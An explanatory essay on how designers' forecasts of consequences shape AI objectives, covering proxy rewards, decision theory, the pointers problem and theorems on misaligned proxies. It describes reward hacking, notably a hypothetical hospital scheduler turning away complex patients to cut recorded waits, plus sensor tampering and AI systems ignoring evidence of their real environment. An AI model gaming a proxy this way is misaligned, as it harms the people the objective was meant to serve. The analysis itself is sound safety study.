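# The Role of Predictive World Models in Specifying Objectives for AI Systems

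## What is a predictive world model, and where does it enter an AI's objective?

A predictive world model is a representation of how the world responds to actions, used to forecast what would follow if an agent took a given action in a given situation. It can be a person's mental model, a simulator, a set of equations, or a trained neural network. An artificial intelligence (AI) system may use a world model to choose its actions. The people who choose the system's objective also rely on one, usually without writing it down, when they judge that pursuing the objective will turn out well. If their forecast is wrong, an objective that looked harmless can do damage, and the error will not be visible in the objective's wording.

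Researchers have not settled on a definition of "world model". *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of work on robots, reports that some researchers reserve the term for systems that generate video, while others apply it to systems that predict compact internal states. Both groups agree that a world model captures an environment's dynamics and the consequences of actions. The idea borrows from psychology. *K-PWM* (2026) illustrates it with a child who expects a scolding after breaking a vase and a dog that expects food for standing on its hind legs. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the term by function, counting any learned model that predicts what will happen given an action, whatever its architecture.

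Predictions that aren't conditional on actions are little help in choosing between them. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a video generator can produce a believable future without capturing what a robot's movements would change in it. A model can also predict well and still omit what matters. For example, a model that forecasts a hospital's waiting times perfectly may contain nothing about what happens to the patients. The game-playing program MuZero learns only what its search needs, such as rewards and promising moves, and never reconstructs what it observes. Wang and colleagues note that a model of this kind may represent two situations identically because they lead to the same reward, even if they differ in a fact that determines whether an action is safe or dangerous.

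### The expected score of a policy

An objective is whatever developers build or train a system to pursue. They may write it as a formula, learn it from people's ratings, or state it in words. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out a compact notation for what happens next.

An *outcome*, written o, is the course of events that follows from what the system does. It can be very large: for an AI agent that maintains a company's software, one outcome is the entire run of future requests, incoming data and test logs. A *policy*, π, is a rule that fixes what the system does in each situation. The *dynamics*, ρ, are the way the world actually responds, so that ρ(o|π) is the probability of outcome o if the system follows policy π. A *reward function*, r, gives each outcome a number. The expected score of a policy is then

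score(π) = Σₒ ρ(o|π) · r(o)

To compute the expected score, multiply each outcome's reward r(o) by its probability ρ(o|π) and add up the results. A policy that leads to an outcome worth 10 with probability 0.8 and to one worth 6 with probability 0.2 has an expected score of 8 + 1.2 = 9.2. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) traces the rule of averaging values weighted by their probabilities to the seventeenth-century theologian Antoine Arnauld.

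A sufficiently capable system finds the policy with the highest expected score. That policy depends on both the reward function, which expresses what somebody wants, and the environment's dynamics, which are a matter of fact.

The *true reward*, r*, scores outcomes as the people concerned would value them. Nobody can write it out in full, so the system optimises a *proxy reward*, r̂, which approximates it. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy scores well on the proxy in a way that does badly on the true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove theorems about proxies that designers fix without knowledge of the dynamics.

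### Three holders of a world model

The formula contains the real ρ, which nobody can look up. The objective's designer, the person giving feedback during training, and the AI system each use their own belief about ρ instead, and these beliefs may differ.

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, show how a supervisor's mistake about the environment gets into a reward. In their example, an agent can press either of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor wants the safe state but has the switches the wrong way round, so any reward the supervisor would approve sends the agent to the unsafe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that no single "true" reward function works for both the supervisor's model and the correct one. That conclusion depends on attaching the reward to pressing a switch. A reward for reaching the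 safe state would be correct whichever switch led there.

People's ratings of behaviour also depend on their beliefs about what it will lead to. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and must choose between two short paths on a grid. Path A leads left. A rater who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, prefers A. A rater with the same goal who believes that the left is a dead end prefers B. If the grid does not wrap, and a learning system assumes that the rater knows this, the system will infer from a vote for A that the rater values the left edge for its own sake. A similar error arises when a system infers goals by watching people act. In simulation experiments, *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) found that a standard inference method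 failed on users with mistaken beliefs about how their actions affected the environment, but that estimating those beliefs first made it possible to recover accurate rewards. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that what an AI system tells raters can also change their forecasts.

An AI system's world model can differ from everyone else's. In four security tests that the AI company Anthropic examined in 2026, the instructions described a closed simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the AI systems on the live internet. The company later judged that the systems had tended to disregard or misread the evidence of where they were.

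### A worked example: the hospital scheduler

A hypothetical case shows how much can depend on one belief. A hospital asks an AI scheduler to minimise the average wait between referral and appointment. The proxy reward is minus that average, in days. Suppose the scheduler can choose between two policies, running an evening clinic or turning away complex cases, which take up long appointments. Four outcomes are possible.

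| Outcome | Average wait | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening clinic, fully staffed; every patient seen | 30 days | −30 | +10 |
| Evening clinic, short of staff; every patient seen | 50 days | −50 | +6 |
| Complex patients turned away; they return as emergencies and displace booked appointments | 70 days | −70 | −5 |
| Complex patients turned away; they do not return and go untreated | 20 days | −20 | −40 |

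The designer believes that the evening clinic will find the staff it needs with probability 0.8, and that patients who are turned away will return as emergencies with probability 0.9. If that were true, turning people away would be self-defeating, because they would come back and lengthen the queue. In reality, the clinic finds its staff only half the time. More importantly, patients who are turned away return with probability 0.1. The rest give up and no longer appear in the hospital's figures.

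| Policy | Expected wait, designer's model | Expected true reward, designer's model | Expected wait, real dynamics | Expected true reward, real dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening clinic | **34 days** | 9.2 | 40 days | 8.0 |
| Turn away complex cases | 65 days | −8.5 | **25 days** | −36.5 |

The figures in bold mark the policy that the objective selects. Under the designer's model, it selects the evening clinic, which the hospital has good reason to want. Under the real dynamics, the same objective selects the policy that leaves sick people untreated. With the clinic at its real 40 days, the selection switches to this policy when the chance that patients return falls below 0.4, so the objective's safety depended on a threshold that the designer never wrote down.

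The harm also requires a scheduler that knows better than its designer. One that shared the designer's mistaken beliefs would have opened the evening clinic. Marklund and colleagues make the same point about their own results, in which the danger comes from competence. (A system whose model is worse than the designer's causes trouble of a different kind when it plans.)

The objective is also at fault because it leaves out patients' health, an omission that the wrong prediction hid. The true reward ranks the evening clinic first under both models, so a designer who could have written it would have needed no forecast. Both explanations of the failure are accurate. Foresight matters because objectives are incomplete, and the designer needs to know which omissions the system would gain by exploiting. A designer who knew that patients would not return could have fixed this case by adding a penalty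 of 17 days to any outcome in which patients go untreated. The penalty raises the expected figure for turning patients away from 25 to just over 40, and the evening clinic ranks first again. However, this repair covers only the loophole that the designer foresaw, and a scheduler might next learn to reset referral dates.

Hospital staff have also found such loopholes. In 2009 the New Zealand government set a target for 95% of emergency patients to be admitted, discharged or transferred within six hours. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, studied four hospitals and found gaming at all of them. Staff recorded visits as over before they had ended, or moved patients to short-stay units to avoid missing the target. Without gaming, about a tenth of the stays recorded as lasting 360 to 369 minutes should be exactly 360 minutes, the longest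 that met the target, but at one hospital 24% were. In England, some hospitals kept arriving patients in ambulances so that the clock would not start. The New Zealand target also brought genuine improvements, and Tenbensel and colleagues found that gaming increased after those improvements.

Turning away hard cases has a parallel in heart surgery. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a review by Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), found that publishing surgical results was associated with modest gains in some outcomes and with the avoidance of high-risk patients, though it did not formally grade the studies behind either finding. This is not evidence about AI systems, but it does show that real hospitals can adopt a policy like the scheduler's and that a measured target can make it attractive.

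### Scoring outcomes or scoring actions

The waiting-time objective is *outcome-based*, meaning it scores what happens, however the scheduler achieves it. An *action-based* objective scores the actions themselves, for instance by how closely they follow a rule or imitate a person. Marklund and colleagues call these two types consequentialist and deontological, respectively. "Offer every referred patient an appointment, in order of clinical urgency" is an action-based objective. A scheduler trained on it can't raise its score by turning people away, whatever it learns about who comes back.

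It also gains nothing by inventing the evening clinic. Outcome-based objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a result without knowing how to reach it. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a cure for cancer. Action-based objectives give up some of that advantage, and the designer still has to predict what the prescribed action will cause. The supervisor with the two switches went wrong by rewarding an action because of a false belief about where it led. With an outcome-based objective, the designer instead has to foresee what a system might do to score well.

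### Wiener's warning and Russell's

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), when the best learning programs played checkers. He expected that people would one day use learning machines to decide when to launch missiles. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from a war game. If the game's rules for victory did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. In another of his examples, a factory programmed for maximum productivity makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

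Wiener thought speed made the problem acute. People correct most mistakes by watching what happens and stepping in, but a fast machine may finish before anyone understands what it is doing. In that case, he wrote, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". By this argument, people must rely more on foresight when they have less chance to intervene later.

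Russell uses the warning to criticise the whole field. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. That works for chess, where the objective is winning and the rules are complete. Outside such settings, he argues, people have very little chance of specifying objectives completely and correctly, and a more capable machine makes any error or omission in the objective more dangerous. A companion essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, gives the example of social media, where an algorithm can maximise clicks by showing people what they like or by changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict.

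Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from human behaviour. He observes that AI researchers in the 1980s accepted uncertainty about the effects of actions but still treated the objective as known. The hospital example suggests that the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate, because the designer chose the objective based on a belief about effects.

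The role of prediction in an AI's objective raises three questions. The first is whether a lack of foresight itself causes harm or only exposes objectives that were already bad. The second is how far people's values depend on their predictions. The hospital's managers, for example, might not be able to say what a shorter wait is worth without some belief about what it does for patients. The third is what designers can do about a lack of foresight, whether by building better models of consequences or by writing objectives that depend less on such models.

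## Can values be stated without knowing what actions will cause?

According to decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, people can decide how good each outcome would be without knowing how likely it is, as long as the description of each outcome includes everything they care about. Few people who state a goal meet this condition, and the hospital managers who asked for a shorter average wait did not.

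### Utilities and probabilities

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the core of the theory in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They imagined a person choosing between lotteries, each with known probabilities of yielding different outcomes. She can compare any two lotteries, and her rankings are consistent. If she prefers one prize to another, she also prefers a lottery offering the better prize to an otherwise identical lottery offering the worse one. No outcome is so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, would decide her choice. Under these assumptions, there is a *utility function*, u, that gives each outcome a number so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

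An interviewer can measure utility in this sense without forecasting anything. For a patient with a damaged knee, suppose full mobility has a utility of 10 and being unable to walk has a utility of 0. The interviewer describes a gamble that would leave her with one or the other, and asks what chance of full mobility would make the gamble as good as her present condition. If she says 60%, her present condition has a utility of 6. The gamble's probabilities are hypothetical, so her answer does not depend on how likely she thinks real surgery is to succeed.

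Suppose that an operation would restore full mobility with probability p and otherwise leave her unable to walk. Its expected utility is 10p. She believes that p is 0.7, which makes the operation worth 7 against 6 for doing nothing, so she books it. Then she learns that the surgeon succeeds only half the time. The operation is now worth 5, so she cancels. Her choice has reversed, but the utilities are still 10, 6 and 0. If we had recorded "wants the operation" as one of her values, we would wrongly conclude that her values had changed.

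Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. The statistician Leonard Savage dropped that assumption in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He treated an action as a function f that assigns an outcome f(s) to every possible state of the world s. He proved that anyone whose choices between actions satisfy his axioms chooses as if she were maximising

V(f) = Σₛ P(s) · u(f(s))

The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* sets out the standard reading, in which P represents an agent's beliefs about the state of the world and u(c) measures how far a consequence c would satisfy her desires. Expected utility then has the same form as the expected score of a policy, with the agent's beliefs in place of the real dynamics. This suggests a division of labour for AI in which people would supply u and engineers would supply the best available forecasts. A better world model would improve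 the system's choices without changing the standard for judging them.

The division works only if the outcomes are complete. Dietrich (2018) writes in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* that Savage's outcomes should ideally capture everything that ultimately matters. "Full mobility" fails this test if, for example, the patient wants it partly so that she can return to work as a gardener. If full mobility has a utility of 11 to her with the job and 7 without it, and she thinks she has a 75% chance of getting the job back, then the original utility of 10 was an average that depended on her forecast (0.75 × 11 + 0.25 × 7). If she hears that the firm is laying people off and lowers the chance to 25%, the utility of full mobility falls to 8. Even a surgeon who succeeds 70% of the time then offers her an expected utility of only 5.6, less than the 6 she has already. Savage himself conceded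 that what people treat as the sure consequence of a decision is usually very uncertain.

An observer may also be unable to separate a person's beliefs from her desires using her choices alone. Suppose the patient is indifferent between a ticket that pays €1,000 if she falls ill next year and one that pays €1,000 if she stays well. She may think illness and health equally likely and value the money equally in both. Or she may put illness at 20% and find money four times as useful when she is ill, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. Savage's axioms rule out the second explanation by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state, but this assumption fits health insurance poorly. Even when someone's choices satisfy the axioms, the probabilities P and utilities u that the theorem yields need not be her actual beliefs and desires, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes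 to Decision Theory*. A system that learns its objective from people's choices has the same problem.

### Goals that carry forecasts

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney built a method around people's habit of stating intermediate goals. In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), he called a goal a *means objective* if it matters because of its effect on something else, and a *fundamental objective* if it is an essential reason for caring about the decision. To tell them apart, he advised asking "Why is that important?" about each goal and then about each answer.

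One of his examples concerns trucks that carry hazardous waste. A planner might start with the goal of minimising the distance the trucks travel, because shorter trips mean fewer accidents. But a short route may run through a large city, where an accident would expose more people. Further questions lead the planner to the health of the people along the route, which matters for its own sake. The original goal depended on the belief that shorter routes are safer, which the words "minimise distance" leave unstated.

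The hospital's managers would answer Keeney's question by saying that patients who wait less recover better and that waiting is unpleasant in itself. The belief about recovery holds only if waits fall because the hospital treats patients sooner, not because it turns patients away. More generally, a means objective is reliable within the range of actions its author had in mind. Distance is a fair stand-in for risk among routes through similar countryside, but a capable system may find routes the planner never considered.

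Designers could therefore try to write only fundamental objectives. That removes some of the designers' forecasts from the objective, but the system then has to do the forecasting. Predicting whether an action will shorten a queue is much easier than predicting whether it will improve patients' health over twenty years, and forecasts of the far future may be too poor to use. Keeney's question also has no natural last answer, because health is also a means to work, family life and much else. Keeney stopped at the objectives that mattered for the decision at hand, so a system with wider powers than its designer expected may need more fundamental objectives than the designer wrote.

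People also overlook consequences for reasons that better information would not fix. In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton gave five causes. The first two were ignorance and error, such as assuming that what worked before will work in new circumstances. The third was the "imperious immediacy of interest", when people want the intended result so much that they don't consider other effects. Fourth, people may ignore the results of an act because their basic values make it a duty. Merton cited Max Weber's account of Protestant asceticism, in which hard work and thrift, practised as duties, produced the wealth that weakened asceticism. Fifth, a public prediction can alter what it predicts. Marx's forecast that workers would grow poorer encouraged them to organise, which slowed the trend.

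A better world model would reduce ignorance and error. It would do less about immediacy of interest or basic values, because in those cases people's desires determine which consequences they try to forecast. A planner determined to cut mileage, for example, is the least likely to consider the effects on the city. Desires can therefore affect the forecasts even though utility and probability are separate inputs in Savage's formula, since the same person supplies both.

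### Dewey on means and ends

The philosopher John Dewey thought it was a mistake to separate the value of ends from the means of reaching them. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he retold Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burned down with pigs inside. The owners touched the pigs, put their burnt fingers in their mouths and liked the taste. From then on, they built houses, shut pigs in them and burned the houses down. Dewey argued that this practice would not be absurd if ends had value independently of their means.

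*Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a more ordinary case. A woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to bridge it is narrow at one end, she has poor balance, and a bear on the far side looks hungry. Getting to the lake now seems less attractive. Learning about the means and the further consequences has changed how much she values the end, so she is not simply looking for means to a fixed end.

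A defender of expected utility can accept all of this. The walker should have ranked "at the lake, unhurt" and "in the ditch with a broken leg", and the pig farmers should have ranked "roast pork and no house". The walker's ranking need not change when she sees the log. On this reading, Dewey's examples illustrate the danger of describing outcomes incompletely. Critics have also accused him of confusing an end with the plan for reaching it.

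Dewey also claimed that people sometimes work out how much a quality matters to them while considering what a choice will do for them, rather than looking up a weight they already give it. For example, a man shopping for a suit may usually care about price and durability and very little about style. If this suit is for job interviews, and the job would pay much more than his present one, he may decide that style matters most this time, or that durability hardly matters because he will need the suit only once. If many values are like this, a designer can't collect a finished utility function before people know their options.

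Dewey accepted that deliberation has to start somewhere, and wrote that judgement at some point runs up against "the brute act of holding something dear". But he thought that people could question any such attachment on another occasion, and he treated value judgements as hypotheses to test by acting on them. His *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) had warned that ends become "frozen and isolated" when people treat them as final, and that this leads to narrowness and, in extreme cases, fanaticism. A reward function that nobody revises after training is an end of this kind. Testing values by acting on them, however, requires mistakes that people can survive and learn from, and Wiener feared that a fast machine would act before anyone had the chance to learn.

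### What people would want if they knew more

Some philosophers have tried to remove the effects of ignorance from values by asking what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), defined a person's good as what an idealised version of that person would want the actual person to want. The idealised version knows everything relevant and makes no errors of reasoning.

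Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie, in his situation, to want clear fluids. It would be no use for the traveller to copy what the informed Lonnie wants for himself, because the informed Lonnie may not be thirsty and knows things the traveller does not.

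Lonnie is an easy case, since he wanted milk to feel better and was wrong about what milk does. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), considered harder choices, between whole ways of life. To compare them properly, the adviser would have to know what living each one is like. But experience of one life affects how a person experiences another. Someone who has lived in several large cities can't find out what village life is like for a person who has never left the village. Sobel concluded that there may be no single point of view from which an adviser could compare all the lives fairly.

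Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), asked why a person should defer to a fully informed version of themselves. Acquiring that much knowledge and experience might change someone's character so much that they became, in effect, a different person, whose advice would carry no special authority. Dewey's philosophy suggests another objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that inquiry never ends, because circumstances change and people imagine new ways to live. People also value learning itself, and a fully informed adviser has nothing left to learn.

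These objections are strongest where a choice would change the person who makes it. They have little force in cases like Lonnie's, where the missing facts concern cause and effect and his basic aim stays the same. Many objectives for AI systems are of that simpler type. The hospital's managers, for example, would not need to change as people to learn that patients they turned away went untreated.

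Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies a similar idea to AI. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so granting his request would not get him the diamond. The paper proposes that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed.

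Yudkowsky also described ways the extrapolation might fail to yield an answer. The prediction might be too uncertain, or a person's extrapolated wishes might contradict each other. The result might also be so far from what people now think that they would struggle to understand it even with an explanation. The last possibility is close to Rosati's worry. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to take these failures into account, and to need more agreement to act than to hold back.

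Values still depend on prediction under this proposal. The AI would need to know where the diamond is and also predict how Fred would change if he learned a great deal more. Nobody could check that second prediction against events, because the better-informed Fred will never exist. The proposal requires more prediction than an ordinary objective does, and it moves nearly all of that work from the designer to the machine.

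### The pointers problem

Even a system that predicted the world perfectly would need to know which parts of the world a person's values are about. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that this is the main conceptual barrier to aligning AI with human values. He uses a deliberately idealised person whose world model is a network of variables, X, linked by cause and effect. She chooses the action A that maximises

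E[u(X) | do(A)]

where do(A) means that she brings A about, and E is an average over what she thinks will follow.

Most of the variables in X are *latent*, meaning she infers them rather than observing them directly. Her eyes register light, from which she infers trees, cars and other people's moods. Her utility function takes these latent variables as inputs. She cares whether her friends are happy, but she can mistake a grimace for a smile. She wants them to actually be happy, not only for her to believe they are, so she doesn't get what she wanted if someone deceives her about it.

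The difficulty comes when an AI with a different and better world model tries to help her. Her model may be wrong, but if the AI makes its predictions with its own model, u may have no inputs, because nothing in that model has to correspond to the variables in hers. Wentworth's clearest example is someone who values the actual happiness of ghosts, not just her own belief that they are happy. If there are no ghosts, it is hard to say what fulfilling her wish would mean.

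Asking a person to rank either pictures of possible worlds or the AI's possible actions does not solve the problem. Wentworth imagines a world with a genocide in a remote country. The pictures don't show the genocide, so the person ranks that world highly. If she ranks a world low because its pictures include news reports of mass graves, the AI may conclude that she objects to the reports. If the AI instead asks her to rank descriptions of its possible actions, she has to predict their effects with her own model of the world, which may lack the concepts needed to represent them. Premodern people, for instance, might have had no way to think about genetic engineering.

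A person's behaviour doesn't fully reveal her values. She may care about people whom her choices will never affect, and those choices can't show how much she cares. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the wider difficulty the value generalization problem. People care about far more than their actions reveal, so an AI has to predict the rest of their values from a small sample. Specifying an objective therefore involves predicting people's values as well as the effects of actions.

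Ghosts are an extreme case, and Wentworth thinks that many latent variables do correspond to something in the world. Even an alien could notice that trees form a repeating pattern and that examining one tells you about others. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* generalises this idea. According to *The Pragmascope Idea*, it holds that distant parts of the world affect each other through fairly simple summaries, that many kinds of mind come to use those summaries, and that the summaries match concepts people recognise, such as temperature. If the hypothesis is true, an AI's model will probably contain most of what people care about, and designers will only have to find it. The 2023 post *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that being able to read a trained system's world model would therefore solve the pointers problem. The theory is still underdeveloped, though. A June 2026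 post, *A Test Suite for Concepts*, criticises the work on it for leaving basic questions open and containing too few precisely worked examples.

AI systems trained on human writing also use words like "tree" and "patient" much as people do, so their concepts of everyday things are less likely to be completely different from people's. Even if a system has the right concept, training still has to make it pursue the patient's recovery and not, say, a chart that would convince a doctor of it. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, notes that people use "the pointers problem" for a cluster of related problems, and having the right concept solves only some of them.

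### When a better model no longer contains the goal

A related problem arises when a single agent learns. Savage assumed a fixed list of possible outcomes, but discoveries add outcomes or split existing ones. The hospital's managers may treat "patient leaves the waiting list" as one outcome until they learn that some patients found treatment elsewhere and others gave up. The number they assigned to the original outcome doesn't determine the numbers for the two new ones.

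Dietrich worked out how a rational person would revise her values in such cases. If the discovery leaves an outcome untouched, its old utility u becomes a·u + b, with the same positive a and the same b for every such outcome. For example, utilities of 0, 6 and 10 might become 3, 15 and 23, so the gap between the second and third outcomes is still four-tenths of the range. Probabilities of unaffected events keep their old proportions. Earlier models of growing awareness changed only the probabilities, but Dietrich found that utilities must change too, and that no choice of scale avoids this in every case. At any moment a person can still have separate functions for values and beliefs, but learning about the world can force her to revise both.

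The problem can be worse for a machine. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its *ontology*, the set of objects and states in its model. Suppose that programmers use classical physics to define the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature in terms of the motion of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its predictions improve, but its goal no longer refers to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. Programmers could avoid it by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which any new model must still predict. De Blanc rejects that solution because people care about the room rather than the readings, and the agent might tamper with the thermometer.

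He proposes a way to translate the goal. His models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from one state to another, and a table A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old model has tables T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁. A translation φ turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. If U(i) is the utility of the old state i, the new state j gets

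U′(j) = Σᵢ φ(i, j) · U(i)

To find φ, de Blanc introduces a translation in the other direction, φ⁻¹. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the prediction back gives φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, which should be close to the new model's direct prediction, T₁ˣ. The same must hold with the models' roles reversed, and a state and its translation should lead to similar observations. He measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A program then adjusts φ and φ⁻¹ to make the total mismatch small.

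De Blanc tried this on an agent whose world model is a corridor with four positions. The agent can move left or right, and can detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Its model is then replaced with one that has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It matched the new second position to the old second and the new fourth to the old third, and split the middle position between those two, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. As one would expect, the new right end has a utility of 1 and every other position has 0.

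The method doesn't account for the reason behind a goal. Suppose the goal in the example had been to stand in the third of the four positions. In the new model, the same φ gives the fourth position a utility of 1 and the middle one 0.496. Whether that is correct depends on why somebody wanted the agent there. If the reason was a power socket in the wall, the agent needs the socket's location, which isn't in the layout of the corridor. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would need too much computation for large models. It applies most directly to objectives that programmers write in terms of a formal model's states. People kept heating their rooms after physicists developed quantum mechanics, and de Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

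### The case against preferences as the target

All of these approaches try to find out what people prefer, or would prefer with better information. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target. They criticise four assumptions: that people act roughly as if maximising a utility function, that rationality requires maximising expected utility, that an AI serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that an AI serving many should satisfy their preferences in aggregate. They present the paper as a broad review and research agenda, and do not claim to refute any of the four assumptions conclusively.

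Their criticism starts with how AI systems learn preferences. A common method assumes that people choose an option c with probability

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

When β is 0, choices are random, and as β grows, people choose the best option more reliably. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human errors are not random noise. People misjudge high and low probabilities, for example, and their choices depend on how the options are described. Learning these biases from the same data is difficult because different explanations can fit it equally well. Changing the signs of both β and U leaves every probability unchanged, so a person who pursues U behaves exactly like one who pursues −U and systematically fails.

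Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the deeper objection that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values, much as Dewey's shopper did. Some values may also be incommensurable, meaning that they can't be traded off on a common scale. A person may then neither prefer one of two options nor be indifferent between them, which a single utility number can't represent. Expected utility theory also doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable, so a cruel person can satisfy its axioms.

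Defenders of preferences can reply that researchers could use incomplete rankings, or several utility functions at once, and still hold that an AI should serve what people want. This would not solve the pointers problem, because the items in an incomplete ranking are still things in somebody's world model.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate and agree on them. An AI that simply satisfied the stated preference of the patient with the damaged knee would book the operation. A good assistant would first tell her that the surgeon succeeds half the time, even though she hadn't asked. This standard doesn't require anyone to calculate how much she values walking, but the assistant must know the surgeon's record, and the people who agree on the standard need some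 idea of how patients will respond to such news.

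## What do theorems say about objectives written without knowledge of the environment?

Several theorems describe what happens when a capable system optimises an imperfect objective. Some hold even if the designer knows exactly how the world works, because the objective leaves out something people value. Others assume that the designer wrote the objective without knowing what the system could bring about. Only the second kind gives a direct reason to think that better foresight would help.

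### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that include only some of what people care about. In its model, a state of the world s is a list of L numbers, one for each *attribute* that a person values. Her utility U(s) increases with each attribute. The attributes draw on shared resources, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also increases with each attribute. The proxy depends on fewer than L attributes, and a robot changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as far as it can.

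Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer's utility is the sum of four attributes, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes can't total more than 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. Well-being is very hard to measure, so she puts only revenue and engagement into the proxy. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the feed starts out good for the community but earns little.

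| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the system helps the designer, because a small loss of diversity frees enough attention for a large gain in revenue. By the end, she is worse off than at the start, even though the proxy has risen throughout. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility eventually fell below its starting level no matter which pair of attributes the proxy included.

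"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy objective leaves out ends at its minimum. While any of them is above its minimum, the robot can lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. The damage depends on how low the minimum is. The paper's main theorem says that true utility eventually falls below any chosen level if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact for every u.) Second, some unmentioned attribute must be able to fall low enough.

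This theorem covers every proxy that rises with each attribute it names, even one written by a designer who knows C perfectly. But she could use her knowledge of C to write a proxy that the theorem doesn't cover. She could reward revenue and engagement up to 5 each and nothing beyond that, so that the system would gain nothing by reducing diversity further. To know that the cap should be 5, she would need a model of how the attributes compete for attention.

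### Correcting the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is to change the proxy as the world changes. At regular intervals, a person looks at the current state and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. To choose which attributes to name, she compares their *sensitivities*:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of shared resource spent on it. At the start of the example, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so revenue and engagement are the right attributes to name. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are all 0.1, and she should stop the robot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that naming the most sensitive attributes guarantees an improvement while the state stays close to where she last checked it.

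The guarantee requires that the robot never damage an attribute the proxy omits unless doing so raises the proxy's value. If the robot might cause such damage without that gain, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. The robot must also change the world slowly compared with the person's checks, and must not interfere when she changes the proxy. Wiener feared that a fast machine would break these conditions. The method still uses a world model, since sensitivity depends on C, but she only needs to know how each attribute affects C now, not where years of optimisation would lead.

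Another remedy is to make the robot hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is also a gain in utility. This is difficult because the robot would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has told it about.

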